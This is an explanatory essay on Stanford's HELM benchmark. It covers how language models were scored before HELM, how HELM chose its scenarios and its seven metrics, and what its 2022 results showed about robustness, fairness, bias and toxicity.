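# HELM and the multi-metric evaluation of language models: what it achieved, what it cost, and how dated reports compare with continuous evaluation

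## How language models were scored before HELM

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) is a Stanford University project that tested many language models on the same tasks and measured several properties of each model besides accuracy. The team released its first results, on 30 models, in November 2022 and stopped adding official results in June 2026. In the years before HELM, researchers assembled larger and larger collections of test datasets but usually reported a single number for each dataset, most often accuracy.

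### From a prompt to a score

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced HELM, treats a language model as a black box. The input is a prompt (a string of text) and a few settings. The output is a completion (the text the model generates) and the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens, the words or word fragments from which it builds text. One setting, temperature, controls how randomly the model chooses each token; at zero, it always picks the most probable one. This definition does not depend on how a developer built the model, so outsiders can test a commercial model without seeing inside it.

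A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. It has a dataset of test instances, each with an input and one or more reference answers, and a metric, which is a rule for turning a model's outputs into a number. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a benchmark.

An anatomy question from MMLU shows how the parts fit together. MMLU is a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues drew the questions from practice exams and other free online material. The anatomy question asks which term means the body's ability to maintain its normal state, and the options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis.

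To put this question to a model, Liang and colleagues write a prompt that begins by announcing multiple-choice questions about anatomy. Five solved questions follow, each with its options and the correct letter. The homeostasis question comes last, with its options lettered A to D, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The evaluators set the temperature to zero and allow only one token, so the model continues the text with a single letter at most. D earns one point and anything else earns none, a metric called "exact match". The model's accuracy on anatomy is its average score over all the anatomy questions. Random guessing would score about 25%.

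Including solved questions in the prompt is called few-shot prompting, a method that OpenAI's GPT-3 made popular in 2020. The examples show the model the task and the expected form of the answer, but they don't change the model itself. Fine-tuning, the main alternative, trains the model further on examples of the task. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU with five solved questions in the prompt and about 37.7% with none.

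Lettered options avoid a hard problem in testing language models. A model could answer the anatomy question correctly in dozens of different wordings, and a program that reliably recognized all of them would itself have to be a good language model. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the "Key Problem" of the field in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. Evaluators can restrict the possible answers, have another model grade free-form answers, or pay people to grade them. Human grading is slow and expensive, and grading models make mistakes. Restricting the answers is cheap and easy to repeat, but this kind of exam is quite different from what most people do with a language model.

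### From one dataset to collections

In the mid-2010s, a typical benchmark covered one task. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) has 107,785 question-answer pairs, with questions that paid crowdworkers wrote about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of text that a system has to find in the passage.

SQuAD's main metric, the F1 score, gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of the system's words that appear in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the system found:

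F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In SQuAD, the reference answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". A system that answers "under gravity" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2/3. Exact match would give it zero. The benchmark score is the average over all questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues reported 51.0% for their system and 86.8% for people, and within months another team reached 70.3%.

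These early systems learned from a training portion of the same dataset, so a high score showed skill at that task and perhaps little else. As researchers began to build models for many tasks at once, they wanted tests that covered many tasks too. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, and whether one sentence follows from another. Each task kept its own metric. The test answers for four of the datasets stayed private, and teams uploaded their systems' outputs to a website for scoring. The site showed the score on each task but ranked systems by the plain average of the nine.

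That average rose quickly. A little over a year after GLUE appeared, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that the best system had scored 88.4 by July 2019, above the estimate of 87.1 for non-expert humans. But a high average could still hide weaknesses. The same system beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks, and models performed near or below chance on some linguistic phenomena in a separate set of diagnostic sentences.

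SuperGLUE, which replaced GLUE, had eight harder tasks and the same kind of overall score. Its designers weighted every task equally because, they said, they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently. A test set of 146 pronoun puzzles therefore counted as much as one of 3,245 questions that people had typed into Google. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the field nevertheless came to treat GLUE and SuperGLUE as general markers of progress. Systems reached roughly human level on SuperGLUE too after about a year.

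GPT-3 changed the scale and method of evaluation. Its developers tested it on 42 datasets by prompting it, whereas earlier teams had trained a system for each task. MMLU followed the same approach and was hard for models at first. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored at about the level of guessing, and the largest scored far below the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts.

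With so many datasets in use, running them all became difficult. The research group EleutherAI built the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a software library that Biderman and colleagues say is meant to run any benchmark on any model in a repeatable way. Its developers deliberately take no position on which benchmarks matter. In 2022, BIG-bench gathered another very large set of tasks in one repository. A model's result grew from one score, as on SQuAD, to a long list with one score for each dataset. Liang and colleagues observe that each dataset in these collections still had one standard metric, usually accuracy, and that researchers who cared about something like toxic output tended to measure it on a separate dataset built for the purpose.

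### What a leaderboard leaves out

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) used basic microeconomics to explain why this was a problem. Utility is the benefit a consumer gets from a good, and the paper treats both leaderboards and the people who use models as consumers. A leaderboard's utility depends only on a model's rank, while a user's also depends on the model's accuracy, size, speed, energy use, robustness and fairness. The top-ranked model therefore may not be the most useful one. Some users may prefer a large model that is 95% accurate, and others a smaller one that is 90% accurate.

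They identify three consequences. Small gains in accuracy help users but earn no credit on a leaderboard unless the model overtakes a rival. Leaderboards also ignore the resources needed to make predictions. GPT-3 had the best results on several tasks when researchers could reach it only through a restricted online service, and with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) it was too large for most of them to run themselves. Finally, a model does not rise in the rankings for handling unusual inputs or working equally well for different groups of people.

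The argument about small gains is the weakest of the three. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a task on which two simple systems score 78% and 81% and the best system scores 92%, and they say the leaderboard gives nobody a reason to build a lightweight model that scores about 85%. But that model would take second place, so the example works only if nearly all the credit goes to first place. This is plausible as a description of the field, but it is an extra assumption. The argument about costs doesn't need it, because a ranking by accuracy alone leaves costs out.

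The two authors list several exceptions. The leaderboard for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, showed model size without ranking by it, and StereoSet ranked models by how unbiased they were. Developers also built more efficient models without leaderboards prompting them. DistilBERT, for example, was 40% smaller and 60% faster than the model it imitated and kept 97% of that model's language understanding. The claim is therefore only that leaderboards added no incentive of their own for such work.

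Since users want different things, no single ranking can suit all of them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed a modest remedy, in which leaderboards would require developers to report figures such as model size, energy efficiency and response time, and each user could then set the weights and re-rank the models. The Dynaboard platform adopted a similar weighted score in 2021. Their proposal would give users more information but also more work, since they would have to decide how many points of accuracy a faster answer is worth.

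### Whether a score can be trusted

More metrics would not help if the scores themselves were poor evidence. Researchers usually separate two questions here.

A test is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. Validity is hard to establish for language models because abilities such as reasoning, unlike a person's height, can't be measured directly, a contrast that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows from social science. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, for which examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on this exam is weak evidence of its general mathematical ability because it doesn't predict how the model will handle larger numbers. In the paper's review of 445 benchmarks from conferences up to 2024, only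 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its target.

Even a valid test can lose its value through contamination or saturation. A test is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases and translations as well as exact copies. Saturation occurs when leading models score so high that the test no longer separates them, as happened with GLUE.

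A result is reliable if it would stay the same under other, equally reasonable choices of questions, datasets or prompts. Biderman and colleagues tested reliability by giving five models the same science questions, from the ARC benchmark, in two common formats. In the "cloze" format, the prompt does not list the answer options, and the evaluator checks which option's text the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The other format lists lettered options, as MMLU does.

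| Model | Accuracy, cloze format | Accuracy, lettered options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Mistral-7B leads Llama-2-7B by under 7 points in one format and by almost 30 in the other. GPT-NeoX-20B looks like a weak but working model on the left and like a random guesser on the right, where it often failed to follow the lettered format at all. The five models rank almost the same in both formats, and the one swap, at the bottom, is within the margin of error. A comparison of three software implementations of MMLU, cited by Biderman and colleagues, is better evidence that rankings can change. The implementations gave the same models widely different scores and ranked them in a different order. Few benchmark designers guarded against such misreadings.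 In the review by Bean and colleagues, 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

This made it risky to compare models by their scores in different publications, as most people did in 2022. On HellaSwag, a popular test of common sense, some developers reported accuracy after fine-tuning and others reported accuracy from prompting. Developers also chose their own datasets and had commercial reasons to choose flattering ones. Biderman and colleagues write that evaluations "are advertisements". Some prominent models had none of HELM's main test datasets in common. The Stanford team therefore set out to compare language models on the same tests under the same conditions, and to measure more than accuracy.

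## How HELM was built in 2022

Liang and colleagues at Stanford listed the datasets used in the published results of more than 40 language models to show how unevenly developers had tested them. They counted 405 datasets. The average model had published results on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios, the use cases on which the team measured all seven kinds of metric wherever they could. The original papers for Google's T5 and a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic had no datasets in common, and the team found no public results for several commercial models, including Cohere's largest.

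The 17.9% figure depends partly on which scenarios the team chose. Nobody had tested any of the models on several of the 16 scenarios, so choosing more popular datasets would have produced a higher average. On the other hand, the team counted results regardless of who had published them or how they had obtained them. The comparison between T5 and Anthropic's model is stronger evidence because it covers every dataset in both papers.

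HELM raised the average to 96.0% for 30 models from 12 organizations. Ten were open models that anyone could download, 17 were available only through their developers' online services, and Anthropic, Microsoft and NVIDIA gave the team private access to the other three. The missing 4% came from technical problems. T5 and four other models did not supply the probabilities that some scenarios require, and AI21 Labs' service returned errors on one dataset and wrong probabilities on others. The 96.0% excludes Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, which were among the most prominent models, because the team had no access to them.

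Bommasani, Liang and Lee announced HELM's results in the post *Language Models are Changing AI*, which describes a year-long effort by 50 people. They set three requirements for a "holistic" evaluation: cover many uses and state which ones are left out, measure several properties in each use, and test every model in the same way.

### From a taxonomy to 16 scenarios

Liang and colleagues began with a taxonomy, a structured list of what one might want to test, and chose from it rather than starting from a collection of datasets. They defined a scenario as a task, a domain and a language. The domain covers the kind of text, who wrote it or whom it is about, and when it was written. One possible scenario is answering questions about doctors' present-day clinical notes in English, and another is detecting toxic Arabic tweets from Egypt. In the test, a dataset represents the scenario.

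To choose the tasks, the team started from the research areas of ACL 2022, a major conference on language processing. It dropped tasks that didn't suit text-only English models, such as translation and describing images, and tasks that users rarely see directly, such as parsing grammar. Five tasks remained, and the team added a sixth group for miscellaneous text classification.

| Task | Datasets for the core scenarios |
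|---|---|
| Question answering (9) | NaturalQuestions with a supporting passage, NaturalQuestions without one, NarrativeQA, QuAC, BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU |
| Information retrieval (2) | MS MARCO, in two versions |
| Summarization (2) | CNN/DailyMail, XSUM |
| Sentiment analysis (1) | IMDB |
| Toxicity detection (1) | CivilComments |
| Other text classification (1) | RAFT |

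The question-answering datasets range from queries people typed into Google to questions about film scripts and common misconceptions. RAFT collects 11 practical tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories. Retrieval was the least natural fit for a language model. For each search query, the evaluators asked the model separately whether each passage contained the answer, then ranked the passages by the probability the model gave to "Yes".

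The team aimed for variety in task, domain and language separately rather than covering every combination, partly because many combinations have no dataset. It found very little test material by elderly writers, for instance. A benchmark built this way can include both toxicity detection and text by marginalized groups without testing toxicity detection on that text. Nine of the 16 core scenarios are also question answering, so a plain average over scenarios gives that task more than half the weight.

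### From 32 desirable properties to seven metrics

The team chose its metrics in a similar way. It took a public list of AI conferences, looked up the research areas each one covers, and listed the properties researchers in those areas want a system to have. The list had 32 properties, including accuracy, privacy, creativity and emotional intelligence. The team then kept only the properties it could measure by sending text to a model and reading the output.

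| What the measurement would require | Properties removed |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of how developers built the model | Privacy, causality, environmental impact, training efficiency and five others |
| A particular model structure, or access to the model's internals | Explainability, credibility, interpretability |
| Knowledge of the wider system around the model | Security, reliability, maintainability, transparency |
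| Knowledge of the social context | Accountability, morality, legality, creativity and five others |

Seven properties passed the selection: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity, and efficiency in use. The team then added training efficiency and environmental impact back under efficiency because some developers publish the necessary figures.

This filter let HELM compare an open model with one behind a commercial service. But it selects properties by how easy they are to measure, and a hospital or a bank might care more about privacy and security than about several of the seven it kept. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that HELM's metrics largely reflect what was feasible with the access they had.

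The team also preferred methods that work on almost any dataset, even when those methods were less precise. Few datasets record the race or gender of the people who wrote the text or appear in it, so for most scenarios the team tested fairness by altering the text automatically.

### How each metric works

In HELM, "accuracy" covers several metrics, because a summary and a multiple-choice answer need different scoring rules. Multiple-choice questions use exact match, and several question-answering datasets use F1. A looser form of exact match ignores capital letters, punctuation and articles. On one version of MS MARCO, the score for a query is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none of the top ten passages is relevant. Summaries get a ROUGE-2 score, which measures how many two-word sequences they share with a reference summary. All of these scores are averages,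 so a model can score well and still do badly for a small group of users.

Calibration concerns the model's confidence, the probability that it assigns to its own answer. If a well-calibrated model labels 1,000 sentences toxic with a probability of 0.7 each, about 700 of them should be toxic. To measure this, the evaluators group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

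ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a model gives ten answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which seven are right, and ten with a confidence of 0.6, of which six are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1. A perfectly calibrated model would score zero. HELM normally uses ten groups of equal size.

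A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. A model that answers every yes-or-no question with a confidence of 0.5, and is right half the time, has a calibration error of zero. HELM therefore also reports accuracy on the 10% of answers about which the model is most confident. This helps an organization judge whether it could let the model handle the easy cases and pass the rest to a person. That arrangement would help little in the example above, because the model is right 65% of the time overall and 70% of the time on its more confident half.

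For robustness, the evaluators alter the input in ways that should not change the answer and keep the model's worst result on each question:

Robustness = average over questions of (lowest score on any version of the question)

Suppose a model answers eight of ten questions correctly in their original wording, and five of those answers stay correct under every typo the evaluators try. Its accuracy is 0.8 and its robustness is 0.5. Robustness can never exceed accuracy because the original wording always counts as one of the versions, so a question the model first got wrong can't raise its robustness, even if a typo happens to lead it to the right answer.

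"Worst case" is a strong term for the main experiments, which used only one altered copy of each question. To make this copy, the team combined several mild changes. They put the text in lower case, shortened phrases such as "it is" to "it's", tried to misspell each word with a probability of one in ten, and replaced each space with one to three spaces. They ruled out searching for the most damaging change because it would have taken too many queries.

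For BoolQ and IMDB, HELM also tests whether a model changes its answer when it should. It uses examples from these datasets that other researchers had rewritten so that the correct answer is different.

HELM measures fairness with the same worst-case calculation but different alterations. The evaluators replace words of Standard American English with African American English equivalents, swap gendered words and pronouns, and exchange names associated with one group for names associated with another. They alter the reference answer to match. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that word swaps imitate African American English poorly, since it differs in more than vocabulary. They made the substitutions wherever possible, expecting to exaggerate differences between groups rather than miss them. When a dataset identifies groups, as CivilComments does for the people mentioned in a comment, HELM also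 compares accuracy between the groups directly.

HELM measures bias in the text a model writes, regardless of whether its answers are correct. The evaluators count words from fixed lists, such as "she" and "mother" or "he" and "father", and compare the result with an even split. In the paper's illustration, a model's output contains five male words and two female ones. The shares, 5/7 and 2/7, each differ from 1/2 by 0.214, which is the bias score. With two groups, the score can range from 0 to 0.5. A second measure, for stereotypes, counts these words only in outputs that contain a particular term. In the same illustration, outputs that mention a mathematician have three male words and one female word, for a score of 0.25. HELM averages such scores over a long list of terms.

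The racial version of this metric is much weaker. It counts surnames from lists for White, Hispanic and Asian people, with no list for Black people. Models also rarely mention these names. On NarrativeQA, all but three models scored 0.667, the highest possible value with three groups. This score occurs only if every name counted comes from the same list, which could happen with just a few names. Liang and colleagues say that researchers have largely not verified that the bias measures are valid.

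HELM measures toxicity with Google's Perspective API, which estimates the probability that a text is toxic. The score is the share of a model's outputs that the tool rates at 0.5 or higher. In the paper's illustration, the tool flags one completion out of three, the apparently harmless phrase "son of an immigrant grocer". The team knew that Perspective makes mistakes, but chose it over newer and possibly better detectors because researchers had already studied its faults in detail.

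Efficiency covers both training and use. Where developers had not reported the energy used in training, the team estimated it by multiplying the number of chips, their average power and the training time, then adding 10% for cooling and other overhead. The team multiplied the energy by the carbon intensity of the local electricity supply to estimate emissions. The resulting rough estimates for BLOOM, which was trained in France, are about 474 megawatt-hours of energy and about 30 metric tons of carbon dioxide. The energy estimate for YaLM, from the Russian company Yandex, is only 16% higher, but its emissions estimate is about 196 metric tons because the team assumed a much more carbon-intensive electricity supply.

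Response speed is harder to compare because a commercial service's response time depends on its hardware and on how many other customers are waiting. HELM estimates how long the developer's own system would take without delays from other customers' requests. For models with a publicly known design, it also estimates how long they would take on one standard set of chips and software.

### The score matrix

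HELM gives each model a score matrix, a table with scenarios as rows and metrics as columns. Sixteen scenarios and seven metrics make 112 cells, and HELM filled 98 of them, or 87.5%.

| Core scenarios | Accuracy and efficiency | Calibration, robustness and fairness | Bias and toxicity | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU | Yes | Yes | No | 20 of 28 |
| CNN/DailyMail, XSUM | Yes | No | Yes | 8 of 14 |
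| The other ten | Yes | Yes | Yes | 70 of 70 |

Eight of the 14 empty cells belong to multiple-choice datasets, where the model only picks an option and so writes no text to check for bias or toxicity. The other six belong to summarization. It is unclear how a reference summary should change when the evaluators alter the article, and the team doubted that robustness and fairness scores would be valid for summarization. Calibration, as HELM defines it, can't be measured for summaries because they aren't plainly right or wrong.

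Some of HELM's bias and toxicity scores provide little information. On IMDB, the expected output is the single word "Positive" or "Negative", and on CivilComments it is "True" or "False", so a model that does these tasks properly has no opportunity to write anything toxic or biased. The scores are more informative for NarrativeQA or the news summaries.

With several metrics on the same task, a reader can see whether a model that gains on one loses on another. The team left combining the results into a single score for later work.

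### The same prompt for every model

The remaining requirement was standardization. HELM adapts a general model to each task through few-shot prompting, normally with five solved examples. If five don't fit within a model's input limit, the evaluators use fewer. For classification tasks, they choose examples that cover the most common answers.

GPT-3's developers had used different examples for different test questions. HELM uses the same five for the whole dataset, which is closer to the situation of someone who has only five examples. This also makes the result depend more on which examples happen to be chosen, so the team ran its tests three times with different sets.

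For most models, the choice of examples made little difference on a typical scenario. The median gap between the best and worst of the three runs was below 3 percentage points for 24 of 28 models. NaturalQuestions with a supporting passage was an exception, with a median gap of about 17 points. GPT-3's largest version, davinci, had F1 scores of 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 on it, so the result of a single run could have been misleading.

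To save money, each run used at most 1,000 test questions per dataset, which makes small differences between models hard to detect. If a model's true accuracy is about 80%, its score on 1,000 questions will fall within about 2.5 points of that figure 95% of the time. The two best models on HellaSwag scored 81.5% and 81.1%, which is too close to establish which is better. Liang and colleagues warn that some of their comparisons may not be statistically significant because of the limited number of questions.

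The format of multiple-choice questions caused a more serious problem. The team compared three ways of presenting them. The lettered format shows the model all the options together. The cloze format presents each option separately and compares their probabilities. The third method also adjusts these probabilities for how likely each option would be on its own, so that common phrases don't have an advantage. The choice of method strongly affected the results for OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, and for Anthropic's model.

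| Presentation of the options | OPT on HellaSwag | OPT on OpenBookQA | Anthropic's model on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 79.1% | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| Separately, with adjustment | 54.8% | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| Together, with letters | 30.2% | 30.9% | 69.6% |

On HellaSwag, OPT was one of the most accurate models when the options were presented separately (79.1%), but little better than random guessing when they were presented as a lettered list (30.2%). The prompts also differed in the number of solved examples, with none in the first case and five in the second. It makes sense that separate options gave the higher score, because HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, and judging how probable a continuation is comes close to what language models learn to do in training. All six models in this experiment did best with separate options and worst with lettered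 ones.

Results on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, are stronger evidence against the idea of a neutral standard. OPT is slightly ahead of Anthropic's model when the evaluators present the options separately, with or without the adjustment. With lettered options, OPT is almost 39 points behind. If each model gets the format that suits it best, Anthropic's model leads by 11 points. Each comparison uses either the same format for both models or the best format for each, yet the size of the gap and even which model leads depend on the comparison.

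HELM's rule for multiple-choice questions was to use the method earlier research favored. If the research didn't favor one, the rule was to list the answers as lettered options, unless they were natural continuations of the question. But the paper's list of default methods leaves HellaSwag and OpenBookQA blank, so readers have to look up the format used for those scores.

The wording of a prompt can matter just as much. On NaturalQuestions with a supporting passage, one variant gave Anthropic's model a score of 67.3% but reduced BLOOM's from around 60% to 8.5%. Most models improved clearly when the prompt included one example instead of none, but adding more examples brought inconsistent gains.

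Bommasani and colleagues rejected the charge that giving every model the same prompt is unfair. They treated prompts as user behavior, and users will not learn which wording works best for each model before typing a question. They argued that a good model should cope with plain language, and that people should be able to switch models without rewriting their prompts. They say they chose simple prompts to encourage models that need no "model-specific incantations". By this reasoning, a model that fails on an ordinary prompt has a real defect, which an evaluation that searched for the perfect prompt would hide.

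This argument defends plain wording well, but it doesn't settle how to present multiple-choice questions. Ordinary users don't attach four answers to a question one by one and compare their probabilities. Evaluators do this for their own convenience, so a benchmark guided by users' behavior has little reason to adopt the method. The argument is also weaker for models built for a different purpose. HELM gave five examples to T0++, an open model from the BigScience project that was designed to work with none, and T5 was not designed to learn from examples in a prompt at all.

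Liang and colleagues write that the OpenBookQA result raises fundamental questions about whether uniform treatment is fair, and they recommend that developers state how others should evaluate their models. HELM's scores therefore show how well a model did under one reasonable set of conditions. They are much better for comparison than scores from 30 separate papers, but they don't measure the best each model can do.

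### Targeted tests, known gaps and the public record

Besides the core scenarios, the team ran seven "targeted evaluations", each aimed at a particular skill or risk, on 26 more scenarios. The language tests include pairs of sentences such as "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores", where the model should assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Other tests cover factual knowledge and reasoning, including mathematics, computer code and legal arguments.

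For copyright, the evaluators gave models the opening of a passage from a book and measured how much of the rest the models reproduced word for word. The toxicity tests measured how often models continued a prompt with toxic text. The prompts came from two datasets, RealToxicityPrompts, whose prompts range from harmless to toxic, and BOLD, which contains mostly neutral sentence openings from Wikipedia, so the team could see how much the output depends on the prompt. The bias tests consisted of questions about people from different social groups. Some questions gave too little information to answer, so the correct choice was "Unknown". Disinformation had no established automatic metric, so the team paid crowdworkers to judge whether headlines and social media posts generated by six models served a given misleading or divisive purpose. Of HELM's 42 scenarios, 21 were new or had not featured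 in mainstream evaluations of language models.

The paper also has a long list of what was missing:

- *Uses and languages.* HELM tested only English. It had no medical, financial or educational text and did not cover newer uses such as writing advertisements, stories and emails. It also left out dialogue, which the team planned to study separately.
- *People.* There was no test of how well models serve people of different ages or social classes, or of distinctions such as caste that matter in other English-speaking countries.
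- *Metrics.* The team gave priority to user experience, to whether a model's handling of language resembles a person's, and to whether a reader can trace where a claim comes from.
- *Methods.* It had not systematically compared few-shot prompting with fine-tuning, or with prompts that ask a model to reason step by step.

Dialogue soon became the most obvious of these gaps. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, about two weeks after HELM's first results, and most people came to encounter language models through conversation.

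Publishing the taxonomy made many of these omissions easy to see, as the team had intended. But it could only reveal gaps in areas that its designers had thought to include. Liang and colleagues took most of their tasks from existing research fields and admit that nobody can list all the uses of language models in advance, since some appear only after the technology exists. They also overlooked some familiar uses, including, by their own account, data-to-text generation, in which a model turns a table or record into prose. They therefore called HELM a "living benchmark", to which they and others would keep adding scenarios, metrics and models.

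The team published its software and all the raw prompts and completions behind its scores. Readers who doubt a toxicity score can look up the text that the toxicity detector flagged, and researchers with a better detector can rescore the same outputs without paying to query 30 models. The archive is especially useful for commercial models, because their developers can change or withdraw them at any time. The team could not rule out such changes even during its own tests, so it recorded when it ran its queries and assumed that the models had stayed the same.

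## What seven metrics showed that accuracy alone did not

A second metric can reveal exceptions, such as a generally accurate model that fails when people misspell words. It can expose a trade-off, where models that score better on one metric tend to score worse on another. It can also change which model a user should choose. HELM's first results include examples of all three, along with some metrics that added very little. The models are long out of date, but the results are still useful evidence about when extra metrics are worth having.

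### Why three of the columns agreed

OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a successor to the original GPT-3, was the most accurate of the 30 models. In head-to-head comparisons on the core scenarios, it was more accurate than the other model over 90% of the time. Liang and colleagues found that it also did best on robustness and fairness. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model was in the top three on all three metrics, though a main competitor, TNLG v2 from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was ten times its size. OpenAI and Anthropic had both used instruction tuning, which means training a model further, with human feedback, to follow instructions, and the team saw this as a likely reason for their models' success.

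Accuracy, robustness and fairness also had very strong positive correlations across the other models on every scenario. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (perfectly matched).

Much of this follows from the definitions, since robustness and fairness are both worst-case accuracy on altered inputs. For questions with a right or wrong answer:

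robustness = accuracy × share of correct answers that survive the alteration

Suppose two models have accuracies of 80% and 60%, and each keeps nine in ten of its correct answers when the evaluators add typos. Their robustness scores are 72% and 54%, so the ranking is the same as for accuracy. The only new information is the share of correct answers each model keeps, which here is the same for both.

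Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of method partly explains the agreement. The fairness result surprised them more, because earlier research using other methods had found trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. But the same formula applies to fairness, so a strong correlation was likely.

The range of models also strengthened the correlation. They ran from 350 million to 530 billion parameters, and their accuracies differed so much that moderate differences in survival rates couldn't change the overall pattern. Two good models are likely to be much closer in accuracy, so robustness may still matter when choosing between them, despite the high correlation across all 30.

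### Exceptions that accuracy did not reveal

On the question-answering scenarios, the alterations typically cost a model 5 to 10 percentage points. Some losses elsewhere in the results were much larger.

| Model and scenario | Type of alteration | Original score | Score with alterations | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNLG v2, NarrativeQA | Robustness | 72.6% | 38.9% | 54% |
| TNLG v2, CivilComments | Robustness | 60.1% | 40.9% | 68% |
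| text-davinci-002, CivilComments | Fairness | 66.8% | 46.3% | 69% |
| text-davinci-002, RAFT | Fairness | 66.7% | 40.0% | 60% |
| OPT, CivilComments mentioning Black people | Robustness | 51.3% | 8.8% | 17% |
| OPT, CivilComments mentioning White people | Robustness | 50.8% | 24.3% | 48% |

TNLG v2 was the third most accurate model on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, but it lost almost half its score when the inputs had mild changes such as typos. A user who saw only its accuracy would not have known this. However, the HELM paper describes the drop inconsistently. Its summary of findings calls the drop serious, while its discussion of question answering says that all models lost 5 to 10 points and names HellaSwag as the only exception for the most accurate models. Anyone relying on the NarrativeQA figure should first check the published outputs behind it.

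The results for text-davinci-002 mattered more in practice, because it was the best of the 30 models at detecting toxic comments. It lost almost a third of its correct answers under the fairness alterations, but its score of 46.3% is still better than guessing. A model that guesses between two answers has one chance in four of being right on both versions of a comment, so it would score about 25%.

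This comparison also helps interpret OPT's results. OPT's accuracy on CivilComments was no better than guessing, which was already enough to rule it out as a moderator. Its score of 24.3% on altered comments about White people is about what guessing would produce. But it scored only 8.8% on altered comments about Black people, which means that the alterations turned more than four in five of its correct answers into wrong ones. OPT's accuracy did not show this gap because it was almost the same for both groups. Liang and colleagues point out that errors like these could censor people who are already marginalized.

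Breaking down an existing metric by group was enough to reveal some important disparities. Anthropic's model had an accuracy of 61.0% on CivilComments overall, 62.8% on comments that mentioned Christians and 54.7% on those that mentioned Muslims. The team also measured how well models predict tweets in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. OPT scored 1.506 on tweets in White English and 2.114 on tweets in African American English, which means it gave the typical next byte a probability of about 35% in the first group and 23% in the second.

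OPT had the best result of any model on these tweets, and every other model had a gap in the same direction. The finding therefore showed a weakness across the whole field but did little to help users choose a model. The two groups of tweets also differ in content, so dialect may not explain the whole gap.

Tests that changed the correct answer were better at detecting models that hardly used the question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the open model GPT-J had an accuracy of 55%, but it answered both the original and the rewritten question correctly only 3.6% of the time. A model that always says "Yes" would show a similar pattern, since it gets many of the original questions right but never both questions in a pair. Even strong models lost more accuracy on these tests. GLM, from Tsinghua University, had the highest accuracy on IMDB film reviews, about 95.5%. It lost only 1.7 points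 to typos and similar changes, but fell to 86.9% on reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the sentiment.

Models rarely produced toxic text when answering questions. On both versions of NaturalQuestions and on QuAC, fewer than 1% of each model's outputs were toxic by HELM's measure. Several models reached 2% to 3% on NarrativeQA, perhaps because of the stories themselves or mistakes by the toxicity detector. HELM's separate toxicity tests showed much larger differences between models. When a prompt was already toxic, YaLM continued with toxic text 15.7% of the time, compared with 2.8% for milder prompts from the same dataset. At least eight other models reached 10% on the toxic prompts.

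This weakens one of HELM's main design arguments. The team wanted to measure every property in the settings where people would use a model, so that toxicity would get the same attention as accuracy. For ordinary tasks, the toxicity scores were useful mainly as reassurance. A dataset built to provoke toxic text, the kind of separate test the team had hoped to move beyond, showed more clearly how models differed.

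### Trade-offs between metrics

The clearest sign of a trade-off between accuracy and bias came from BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. The three most accurate models were also the only ones whose biases matched common social stereotypes on questions with too little information to answer. Judged by accuracy alone, text-davinci-002 would have looked like the obvious choice for this kind of task. It was right 89.5% of the time, followed by T0++ at 48.4% and TNLG v2 at 44.9%. No other model exceeded 40%, and guessing among the three answer options would give about 33%.

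The evidence for a general trade-off is weak, though. Only one model scored far above chance, and the biases of models that were nearly guessing may mean little. When the questions contained enough information to answer them, the pattern disappeared and all the models' biases ran against the stereotypes.

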